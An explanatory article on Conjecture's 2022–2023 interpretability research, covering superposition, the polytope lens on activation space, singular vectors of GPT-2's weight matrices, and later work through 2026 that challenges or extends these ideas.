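# Conjecture's interpretability research, 2022–2023: polytopes, weight SVDs and sparse autoencoders

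## Conjecture's interpretability team and the problem it took up

Conjecture is an AI safety company in London. From its founding in March 2022 until early 2023, a small team there worked on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining its internals. This is often compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network does its task well, but the resulting weights have no labels describing what they do. Safety researchers want to understand the computation so that they can check a model for problems such as deception before it deceives anyone.

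Researchers have to decide what the parts of a neural network are before they can label them. Conjecture's team tried three answers within a year: regions of activation space, the main directions of weight matrices, and large learned dictionaries of directions. It tried all three on the judgement that the single neuron, the obvious choice, was the wrong one.

### Neurons, features and superposition

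A neuron is one unit of a network layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function, which outputs a single number. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For a given input to the network, a layer's outputs form a list called the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

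Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then the MLP processes each token separately through a large set of neurons. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation on the current token and $d_i$ is a vector that is the same for every token.

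A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog" or "legal text". Some neurons seem to stand for a single feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Labelling such a neuron does little to explain what the network is doing when the neuron fires.

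An explanation from the AI company Anthropic shaped Conjecture's work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. Word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words, gave early support for this view. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction runs along that neuron's axis.

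Features need not align with neurons. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with the neuron axes. A word embedding has no special axes, because one could apply any invertible linear transformation to it, undo that transformation in the next weights, and have the same model. The same is true of the residual stream, so researchers have to find meaningful directions there by some means other than looking at individual coordinates.

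Superposition is the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The features therefore interfere with each other: when one is present, others that are absent also appear weakly present.

Three features in a plane are enough to show how this can pay. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so let the three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

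$$w_1=(1,\,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores an input by adding the directions of the features present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is present, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0, 0, exactly the original input.

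When features 1 and 2 are both present, the stored vector is $w_1+w_2$ and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU still removes the false reading for feature 3, but features 1 and 2 are recovered at only half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every readout is zero.

So the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each one appears independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The triangle's expected squared error is $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 perpendicular directions, drop feature 3 and always guess its average value, which gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle is better whenever $p$ is below one third. Its error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's at $p=0.01$, but more than twice as large at $p=0.5$. This is what people mean when they say superposition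 needs sparse features. According to Elhage and colleagues, the equilateral triangle is the best two-dimensional arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features.

In their experiments, networks learned such arrangements through training alone. One network had to compress 20 made-up features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Without a ReLU, it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense, but as they became sparser it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Because the experimenters had invented the features, they could compare what the network had stored with the true features. That check isn't possible in real networks, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would generalise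 to them, though they expected superposition to.

They also said that a solution would be a way to list every feature in a model, so that one could make claims about all of them. They saw two basic routes, which could be combined. One is to train models without superposition, which is easy in toy models but probably expensive in real ones. The other is to find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, the route Conjecture would take with sparse autoencoders.

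Two months later, Conjecture's team set out its own view of the field in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (16 November 2022), which draws on conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. The team called the case for superposition "compelling" but warned against blaming it for everything. Researchers disagreed about how central a problem superposition was and how tidy networks would turn out to be, with clean features at one extreme and irreducible masses of correlation at the other.

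Later work gives some support to one of the worries in that post, that a network might assign different features to vectors that point the same way and differ only in length. Someone who looked only at directions would then miss part of what the model represents. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) demonstrated something close to this in common language models, using a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. The vector was built for this purpose, so the result does not show that models store their own features this way, but it does show that the later layers can respond to one direction in several ways, depending on the vector's length.

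### The team, its publishing policy and its change of agenda

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, with five early employees. Black, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun did most of the interpretability work. Black and Sharkey led the polytope paper, Millidge and Black wrote the post on singular vectors, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote the report on sparse autoencoders.

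In *Conjecture*, a retrospective dated 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) concluded that most of the company's efforts in its first months had made no meaningful progress on alignment. This included the interpretability research, which had produced no new method for making networks more interpretable. They wrote that the team had also spent too long polishing the polytope paper, because the founders had overestimated how much this would help with raising money and had not wanted to embarrass themselves.

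They now called this "a bad policy". Conjecture would do research in short cycles and publish faster, including "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff". Its infohazard policy, a set of rules for keeping potentially dangerous findings secret, would still apply. The interpretability team had already switched to short cycles and, by the founders' account, had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. Two of the team's publications are best read as products of the new policy. The post on singular vectors appeared within a week of the retrospective, and the sparse autoencoder report, labelled interim, followed about two weeks later.

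Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported the change in a comment on the retrospective. Nanda argued that the field had a lot of small, useful work that nobody had written up, and that a company outside academia could publish partial results without fear that someone else would finish them first. Alex Flint, another commenter, was less sure. Flint thought progress on alignment had mostly come from people who thought about a problem for a long time, and asked how the team would choose what to do in a two-week sprint.

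In the retrospective, Conjecture also announced that limited funding would push it towards a single unifying agenda. That agenda, *Cognitive Emulation*, was public by 27 February 2023. It proposes building AI from understood components that reason in human-like ways, so that the builders can predict and limit what the system can do. Conjecture's stated reasons were that the race towards ever more general and powerful models is intrinsically dangerous, and that a system with predictable bounds is a far simpler goal than a fully aligned one.

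Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. Sharkey and Braun went on to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation in London.

### The 2026 challenge to the premise

Conjecture's search for an alternative to single neurons was unnecessary if neurons were the right unit after all. For several years, few people in the field argued that they were. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those learned by sparse autoencoders. A long essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire brought the argument to a wide audience in October.

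In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced superposition to the field. A car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to collect. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now disputes this, reporting that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's architecture. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron that fired for cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

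Neurons in many recent language models can take large negative values as well as large positive ones, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity develops from a single original function. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

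The 90% figure is tentative because the audits are preliminary, and Cammarata himself notes that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A sceptic could say that "iy" and "do it yourself" are two things with a shared history. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

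Goodfire followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only some blocks of its neurons on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given short written descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the test was easy because the comparison was with random text. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

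It is less clear how far the sparsity result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each must keep. In the Gemma 3 family of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, though the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold. Both shares are well above the 7.8% that Goodfire's model needed. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than others, so Goodfire's test model, which is of this type, may be a favourable case. However, Cammarata finds mixture-of-experts and dense models roughly similar.

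In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its only effect on the output is to add "John".

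This claim is narrower than saying that every neuron has one meaning, but some practical results support it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap find that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

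Even if the challenge succeeds for MLP neurons, there may still be superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but none among the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If so, the residual stream would still need to be described in units other than its own coordinates.

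## Polytopes as regions of activation space

In 2022, most researchers who had stopped using single neurons as the units for analysing neural networks used directions in activation space instead. Conjecture's team thought directions also had problems. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposed describing a network by regions of its activation space, because the network applies the same transformation to every point within such a region. The team posted the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 23 September 2022 and released it as a paper in November.

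### Two arguments against directions

One argument is that superposition makes some directions polysemantic, so the network must use its activation functions to separate features. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron with a high enough threshold fires only when both are active. A purely linear description omits this threshold, which separates cars from the other features.

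The other argument is that changing a vector's length can change its meaning. If a vector's direction determines which feature is present and its length determines how strongly, then doubling the vector should give the same feature, only stronger. But in a network with ReLUs, a longer vector can switch later neurons on or off, which changes the direction of later activation vectors. When the team scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network's prediction changed to "cheetah". The new predictions were often related to the old ones, which the team took as a sign that the directions view was partly right. But that view lacked an account of the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

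Two neurons are enough to show the effect. The first computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2-1)$. Each input gets a code with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

| Input multiplied by | Input | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4) | 00 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 10 | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (2.4, 1.2) | 11 | (1.4, 0.2) |
| 5 | (4, 2) | 11 | (3, 1) |

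All four input vectors have the same direction but different lengths. The layer outputs zero for the shortest, a signal from only the first neuron for the second shortest, and a mixture of signals from more than one neuron for the two longest.

### Polytopes and spline codes

Each neuron's threshold is a flat boundary. In the example, the boundaries are the lines $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, which cut the plane into four regions. The same neurons are on throughout a region, so there the layer acts as a single affine map: it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the map in the region with code $c$ is

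$$f(x)=D_c(Wx+b),$$

where $D_c$ is a diagonal matrix with the code along its diagonal. Later layers add boundaries of their own, which bend where they meet earlier ones. Because one affine map followed by another is still affine, the whole stack of layers applies one affine map per region.

These regions are the polytopes. They are convex, have flat sides, and may extend to infinity. (Elhage and colleagues used the same word for the shapes that feature directions form in their toy models. Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, use it differently again, for networks that describe each input by its alignment with a set of learned "aspects".)

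Black and colleagues call the string of ones and zeros a spline code. It has one digit for every neuron in the layers under study, so it identifies both a region and a path through the network. A network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ codes. Some of these are geometrically impossible (three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight), but a real network still has an enormous number.

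The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of digits in which they differ, so 00 and 11 are at distance 2. Polytopes that share a boundary differ by a single neuron, so they should apply nearly the same map unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Sharkey acknowledged in the forum discussion that the difference between the maps has no bound unless the weights do. There are too many polytopes for any single one to usefully represent a feature, so the team proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar maps.

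Most of the mathematics already existed. Nair and Hinton had described the regions in 2010, Srivastava and colleagues had clustered the codes of a small digit classifier in 2015, and Balestriero and Baraniuk had developed a theory of networks as splines, which are functions assembled from simple pieces. Black and colleagues brought these ideas to mechanistic interpretability, where few people had used them, especially for language models.

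The description is exact for ReLU networks made only of MLP layers. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which blurs the polytope boundaries and makes the codes approximate. The team did not resolve how to handle attention, which multiplies activations from different tokens together.

They also expected that scaling an input within a polytope would not change the output's direction, which is strictly true only where the map's constant is zero. In the table, tripling the input gives (1.4, 0.2) and multiplying it by five gives (3, 1). These outputs point in different directions, although both scaled inputs have code 11.

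### Three predictions and their tests

If regions are the right unit, a direction that seems to mean several things should pass through several regions that each mean one thing. The team first checked whether small regions have single meanings. They took one activation vector per image at a fixed position in InceptionV1. For GPT-2 small, they took vectors for six tokens per text, each covering all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer. They grouped the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points.

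Most clusters had a recognisable theme, such as one type of animal, DNA strings or an emotional state. Clustering GPT-2's spline codes by Hamming distance also produced recognisable themes. In early layers, "http" and "https" shared a cluster, and a cluster in later layers contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. A code does not record how strongly each neuron fired, but its on/off conditions together confine the activation vector to a small region.

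This is weaker support than it looks, because networks are roughly smooth functions, so activation vectors that lie close together should have similar meanings whether or not polytopes matter. Black and colleagues make this point, and add that it is why nearest-neighbour search works. They also judged the clusters by reading examples, and put a question mark after one of their labels. A commenter on the forum post wanted a harder test that would project the activations onto a single polysemantic direction and check whether the positions along it fall into meaningful clusters. A positive result would have been surprising, and much better evidence.

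The comparison with directions gave evidence against the bolder version of the idea. The team extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorization, which reconstructs activation vectors by adding shared directions and never subtracting them. They then looked at which spline-code clusters lined up with each direction, since a direction with several meanings should match several unrelated clusters. The directions were largely monosemantic. The team also found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1, even though the individual neurons still looked polysemantic. So some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer, as the rival view predicts.

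The second prediction was that more boundaries lie between inputs that a network has to tell apart. Black and colleagues measured boundary density in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors. Without this division, images of different classes could have more boundaries between them just because they tend to lie further apart. In the two-neuron example, the first and third inputs are 1.79 apart and differ in two digits, a density of about 1.1.

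Boundary density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance ($t=-14.7$). It was absent in an untrained network and grew in layers closer to the output, where features have more to do with class. Two pictures of dogs, for example, may share few lines and curves, but both contain fur and a dog's face. When the team moved gradually from one image's activations to another's, boundaries tended only weakly to be densest where the predicted class was changing. The boundaries therefore reflect something the network has learned about classes, but this is far from being able to identify features from them.

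The third prediction addressed the scaling problem. If polytopes limit how far a direction keeps its meaning, then scaling an activation vector should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. In InceptionV1, boundary density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector. Beyond the original vector, boundaries became sparser, but the predicted class kept changing. The team concluded that boundaries marked only the inner limit of a direction's valid range.

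The same peak appeared with random noise in place of an image's activations, so it looks like a property of the trained network as a whole rather than a limit on the meaning of any particular feature. The class changes further out don't require any neuron to switch on or off. Within one polytope, each class score rises or falls in a straight line as the vector grows, so one score can overtake another.

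### What the critics said

Neel Nanda accepted the geometry but questioned whether it explained what a network had learned. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so an accurate description of them isn't evidence that the network organises meaning this way. The team's comparisons with untrained networks partly answer this objection, because the class difference and the peak near the origin appeared only after training.

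Nanda also thought the team had misdescribed the rival view, because people who study directions do not assume that networks are linear. They look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinearity, and the circuit they want to explain is how the nonlinearity turns one set into the other. Nanda's example was a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* also covers this example.

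Sharkey had argued in the same exchange that meaningful polytopes and meaningful directions could coexist. If every boundary ran through the origin, scaling a vector would never move it across a boundary, and polytopes would in effect be directions. He said polytopes were needed only to explain what a perfectly linear model could not.

The paper contains a better reply to Nanda. Even if researchers had a complete list of a layer's feature directions, each combination of active features would interfere in its own way, so it would be hard to predict which later neurons fire without running the calculation. Black and colleagues concede that this problem disappears if interference on real inputs is always negligible. The disagreement depends mainly on whether it is, and their experiments did not measure this.

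Nanda's other objection was specific to transformers, which apply LayerNorm to the residual stream before each layer. LayerNorm rescales every vector to roughly the same length. A follow-up post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, explained that in a single MLP layer, vectors that point the same way therefore become the same vector before they reach the neurons, so they always get the same affine map. All the inputs in the table above would produce the same output.

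In that title, "monosemantic" means only that a layer applies one map to everything along a direction, not that people can understand the direction. The argument also applies to a vector only when that vector is the entire residual stream. In practice the stream is a sum of many features, and strengthening one of them changes the direction of the sum and can move it into a different region. A commenter pointed this out, and the post's author agreed. This change in direction also explains how the steering vector that Hewitt built in 2026 could have different effects at different strengths in models that normalise their activations.

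Another objection was that polytopes do not break a representation into parts. One commenter wanted a "sunny day" feature that could be combined with a picture of a duck to give a duck on a sunny day, and did not see how regions could provide one. Sharkey agreed that this was a major open question and called clustering a "non-decompositional" approach. A small region may have a single meaning that is a combination of features. If ten properties can each be present or absent independently, clustering needs 1,024 groups to cover the combinations that ten directions could express. Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the spline codes instead, but strongly expected these directions to interact, so they could not simply be added together.

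Two months after the forum post, Conjecture judged the current practical utility of polytopes "negligible", because the work had given researchers nothing concrete to do differently, though it might bring such advances closer. A week later, the team published evidence that directions in GPT-2's weights were often easy to interpret, which seemed to support the view it had just criticised.

### Later work on regions

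Later work has given little support to the individual polytope as a unit of analysis. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activation vectors in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's and measured how much the model's output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between two similar prompts, about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed at a steady rate.

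They interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where small changes to the activations have little effect. Randomly initialised models showed no such regions, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along a path that crossed one stable-region boundary. The signs of these gates define the polytopes in that model. The count covered only the last layer and compared only the two ends of the path, so the path probably crossed more polytope boundaries than the count shows.

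If so, nearly all polytope boundaries make no noticeable difference to the output, and a list of them would describe the model poorly. The result is less of a problem for the team's proposal that features are groups of polytopes, though Hamming distance may be a poor way to find the groups, since thousands of flips can matter less than one jump. The evidence on size is indirect, and Janiak and colleagues did not see the same pattern in Gemma models.

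Anyone who steers models also has a practical reason to ask whether a straight line through activation space stays meaningful. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reports that, in a model of a simple simulated car, moving the activations in a straight line between two car positions took them through "voids" where the output became garbled. Some paths passed through the activations for an unrelated position, and the car appeared to teleport there.

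*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) applies spline theory to sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activation vectors from a few learned directions at a time. It shows that a sparse autoencoder also has polytopes, one for each set of directions that can be active together. K-means clustering is a simpler related method that replaces every point in a region with the region's average. Black and colleagues had noted this link in 2022, describing clustering as a dictionary in which only one element can be active at once.

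Budd and colleagues also examine how sharing directions between regions affects accuracy. The most accurate autoencoder of this general type would fit a separate set of directions in each region, but the first number in its code would then mean unrelated things in different regions. A sparse autoencoder has a larger error, but each number in its code keeps the same meaning in every region. In a small test on 100 points in three clusters, its error fell between those of k-means and the version with local directions. Local directions, which the team argues nonlinear networks call for, fit better but have to be interpreted again in every region.

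Two papers from 2026 come close to ideas from the original forum discussion. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, look for features as directions among summaries of the local affine maps, instead of among the activations. For an input $x$, the summary, or centroid, is

$$\mu(x)=J(x)^{\top}\mathbf{1},$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the local map and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, so the formula adds up the matrix's rows. In the two-neuron example, the centroid for code 10 is (1, 0), which is the code itself. For any single ReLU layer, it is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. Looking for directions among centroids is therefore close to what Sharkey had suggested doing with spline codes.

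Centroids are attractive because they depend on what the network does with an input, whereas activation vectors can contain information that later layers ignore. Walker and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothing that they had tinted in ten colours, varying how well the colour predicted the label. They report that centroids were less likely than activations to suggest a colour feature that the network did not use. Centroids also gave sparser dictionaries in image models and interpretable circuits in GPT2-Large. But summing the rows discards most of the matrix, so two quite different maps can have the same centroid.

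The commenter who asked about ducks in 2022 also guessed that the answer might be that pictures of sunny days share a subset of neurons in the same state, whatever the other neurons are doing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea for sparse autoencoders in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They think a full on/off pattern is too small a unit, because it fixes the state of every neuron, and a single neuron is often too broad. Their unit is the region where a chosen few neurons are all on and the rest can vary. In the two-neuron example, choosing only the first neuron merges polytopes 10 and 11 into one region.

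Unlike clusters, these regions can overlap, so one picture can belong to both the duck region and the sunny-day region. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in an autoencoder with ReLUs, such a region is always convex. It can therefore isolate a concept only if no other data lie within or right up against the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples. If the examples of one concept form a ring around those of another, no choice of neurons can isolate the ring.

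## Singular vectors of GPT-2's weights

In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black returned to studying directions, but looked for them in GPT-2's weights instead of its activations. Unlike activations, weights stay the same for every input once training ends, so the method doesn't require running the model on any text. They hoped it could become a low-compute first check for harmful behaviour, much like scanning source code before running it.

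### Read, scale, write

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple steps. Each step measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies that number by a strength, and writes the result along another direction:

$$M=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that step $i$ reads, $u_i$ is the direction it writes, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the step's strength. Both vectors have length 1, and the steps are ordered from strongest to weakest. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions.

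A small example has two steps. The first reads and writes along (1, 1) with strength 3, and the second reads and writes along (1, −1) with strength 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the first step contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the second contributes (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (2, 1). Deleting the first step leaves only the last matrix. It sends (1, 1) to zero but treats (1, −1) exactly as before. (In most matrices, unlike this one, a step reads and writes along different directions.)

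### Turning vectors into words

Millidge and Black applied SVD to the matrices that connect GPT-2's layers to the residual stream. An MLP has an input matrix, which reads from the stream into the neurons, and an output matrix, which writes back to it. In an attention head, the QK matrix determines how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, and the OV matrix determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The OV matrix reduces the residual vector to 64 numbers and then expands it again, so its SVD has at most 64 nonzero singular values.

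The method is short:

1. Compute the SVD of an MLP matrix or a head's OV matrix.
2. Take the singular vectors on the side that faces the residual stream. For the OV matrix, where both sides do, Millidge and Black used the write directions.
3. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix, which GPT-2 normally applies to the final residual vector to give each of its roughly 50,000 tokens a score.
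4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

This assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing in the middle of the network as it does at the end. Both a vector and its negative are worth reading, because flipping the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the matrix unchanged. In one late head, a vector gave words about fire and its negative gave words about ice.

Other researchers had already read individual neurons' output weights in this way. When Millidge and Black tried it, most neurons gave lists of unrelated tokens, which they took as further evidence that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. But the test covers only a neuron's output and can't show when the neuron fires, which is what Goodfire measured in 2026.

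### How many directions are readable

Heads in the late layers of GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers, gave the clearest results. In head 10 of layer 22, one vector corresponded to words about writing, and others to words about recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Head 3 in the same layer had no overall theme, but its individual vectors corresponded to words about frost, rain, killing and dogs. Some heads gave mostly punctuation or nothing recognisable. Matrices of random numbers gave no clusters, so the clusters depend on something the weights acquired in training.

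The first singular vector of a head usually just corresponded to very common words. Davis Brown, who had applied the SVD to image classifiers, reported a similar pattern. The top direction in one network tended to respond to fur or hair, which many image classes share.

To count the readable directions, Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 directions of every MLP input matrix by hand. The 960 labels took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. They rejected directions that clearly mixed several themes, and noted that these were evidence against the view that every direction has one meaning. Deeper layers had a larger share of readable directions. Within a matrix, the strongest direction was usually unreadable, those in the middle were the most readable, and later ones became less readable again.

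Labelling the first 50 OV singular vectors of every head in GPT-2-XL by hand would have taken about 330 hours, so Conjecture's researchers used GPT-3. One prompt asked it what a list of tokens had in common, and another asked whether the proposed answer was right. A vector counted as readable only if it passed both. GPT-3 labelled the first 30 singular vectors of each MLP input and output matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large. The readable share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. It stayed at roughly 70–80% regardless of a vector's rank by singular value.

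The hand labels had varied with that order, and Millidge and Black called the mismatch "a major inconsistency". Their prompt may explain part of it. One of its worked examples described a list of common words and punctuation marks as mostly prepositions. The human labellers had rejected such lists in the first singular vector, but the prompt gave GPT-3 an example of accepting one. GPT-3 also tended to invent meanings for unreadable lists, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. The 70–80% figure is therefore probably somewhat high.

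*Traveling Words* (2023) reproduces the basic observation using both the read and the write directions of OV matrices. Most heads in the last layer gave recognisable themes, such as jobs and industries, but only one head in layer 5 did, and none in layer 0.

Millidge and Black found no interpretable singular vectors in the QK matrices. They suspected this was because attention often matches tokens by grammar or position. An induction head, for example, attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, regardless of what that token is, so a list of words would not describe its rule.

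### Finding and deleting directions

Millidge and Black proposed two uses for the vectors. One was a search tool, which adds up the embeddings of the words a user types and returns the singular vectors closest in direction. Words about fire returned a fire vector in layer 22, and also vectors for ice and rain, which pointed the opposite way. The translation between words and vectors was rough. Even when the query consisted of a vector's own top tokens, its cosine similarity to that vector was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

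The other use was editing. To remove a direction, one subtracts its step from the matrix, as in the small example above:

$$M' = M-\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Deleting a singular vector is a rank-one edit, which changes only how the matrix maps one input direction to one output direction. Unlike some other editing methods, it requires no training. Millidge and Black deleted a fire-related vector from one layer-22 head and gave the model a prompt that made "fire" a very likely next word. The word's probability fell much more than when they deleted other vectors from the same head.

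Such an edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many other layers do similar processing. Useful edits would have to remove several directions at once, and the team had not yet worked out how to choose them. One commenter proposed removing every output direction related to fire and checking whether the model could still predict the word "fire". Another asked what would happen if all the readable directions, or all the unreadable ones, were deleted. Millidge and Black had not tried this and expected it to damage the network too much to be informative.

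The fire result is also weaker evidence for singular vectors than it may seem. A late head writes almost directly to the output, so removing any part of what it writes that points towards "fire" should lower that word's score, even if that part isn't a singular vector.

### From readable words to the network's own units

A readable list shows that a vector lines up with a group of related words, but the network might still compute with other directions. Commenters on the post gave several reasons to suspect this.

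One problem arises when singular values are nearly equal. The two matrices below are almost identical:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.01&0\\0&1.99\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0.01\\0.01&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 2.01 and 1.99, but the singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, and those of the second lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the two values were exactly equal, any perpendicular pair could serve as the singular vectors. A commenter had noticed that the singular values in the post's graph of an OV matrix looked almost equal, in which case the vectors would be largely arbitrary.

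Millidge and Black replied that the graph was misleading. It included the singular values beyond the 64th, which are practically zero, and the sudden drop made the first 64 look alike. A corrected graph showed the first 64 falling steadily, with reasonable gaps between them.

That answer works better for the first few vectors than for later ones in large matrices. Conjecture's short post *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) reported that the singular values of GPT-2-medium's weight matrices roughly follow a power law before dropping off sharply. Under a power law, the relative gap between neighbouring values shrinks further down the list. If each value were proportional to one over its rank, the 30th would exceed the 31st by only about 3%. According to the documentation for TransformerLens, a software library that now includes the method, numerical instability makes the results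 inconsistent from one device to another.

Another difficulty is that the SVD can't return more directions than the matrix's rank, which is at most the smaller of its two dimensions. If a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream uses 10,000 feature directions, the SVD of any one matrix misses most of them. The SVD also returns only perpendicular directions, whereas superposition requires non-perpendicular ones.

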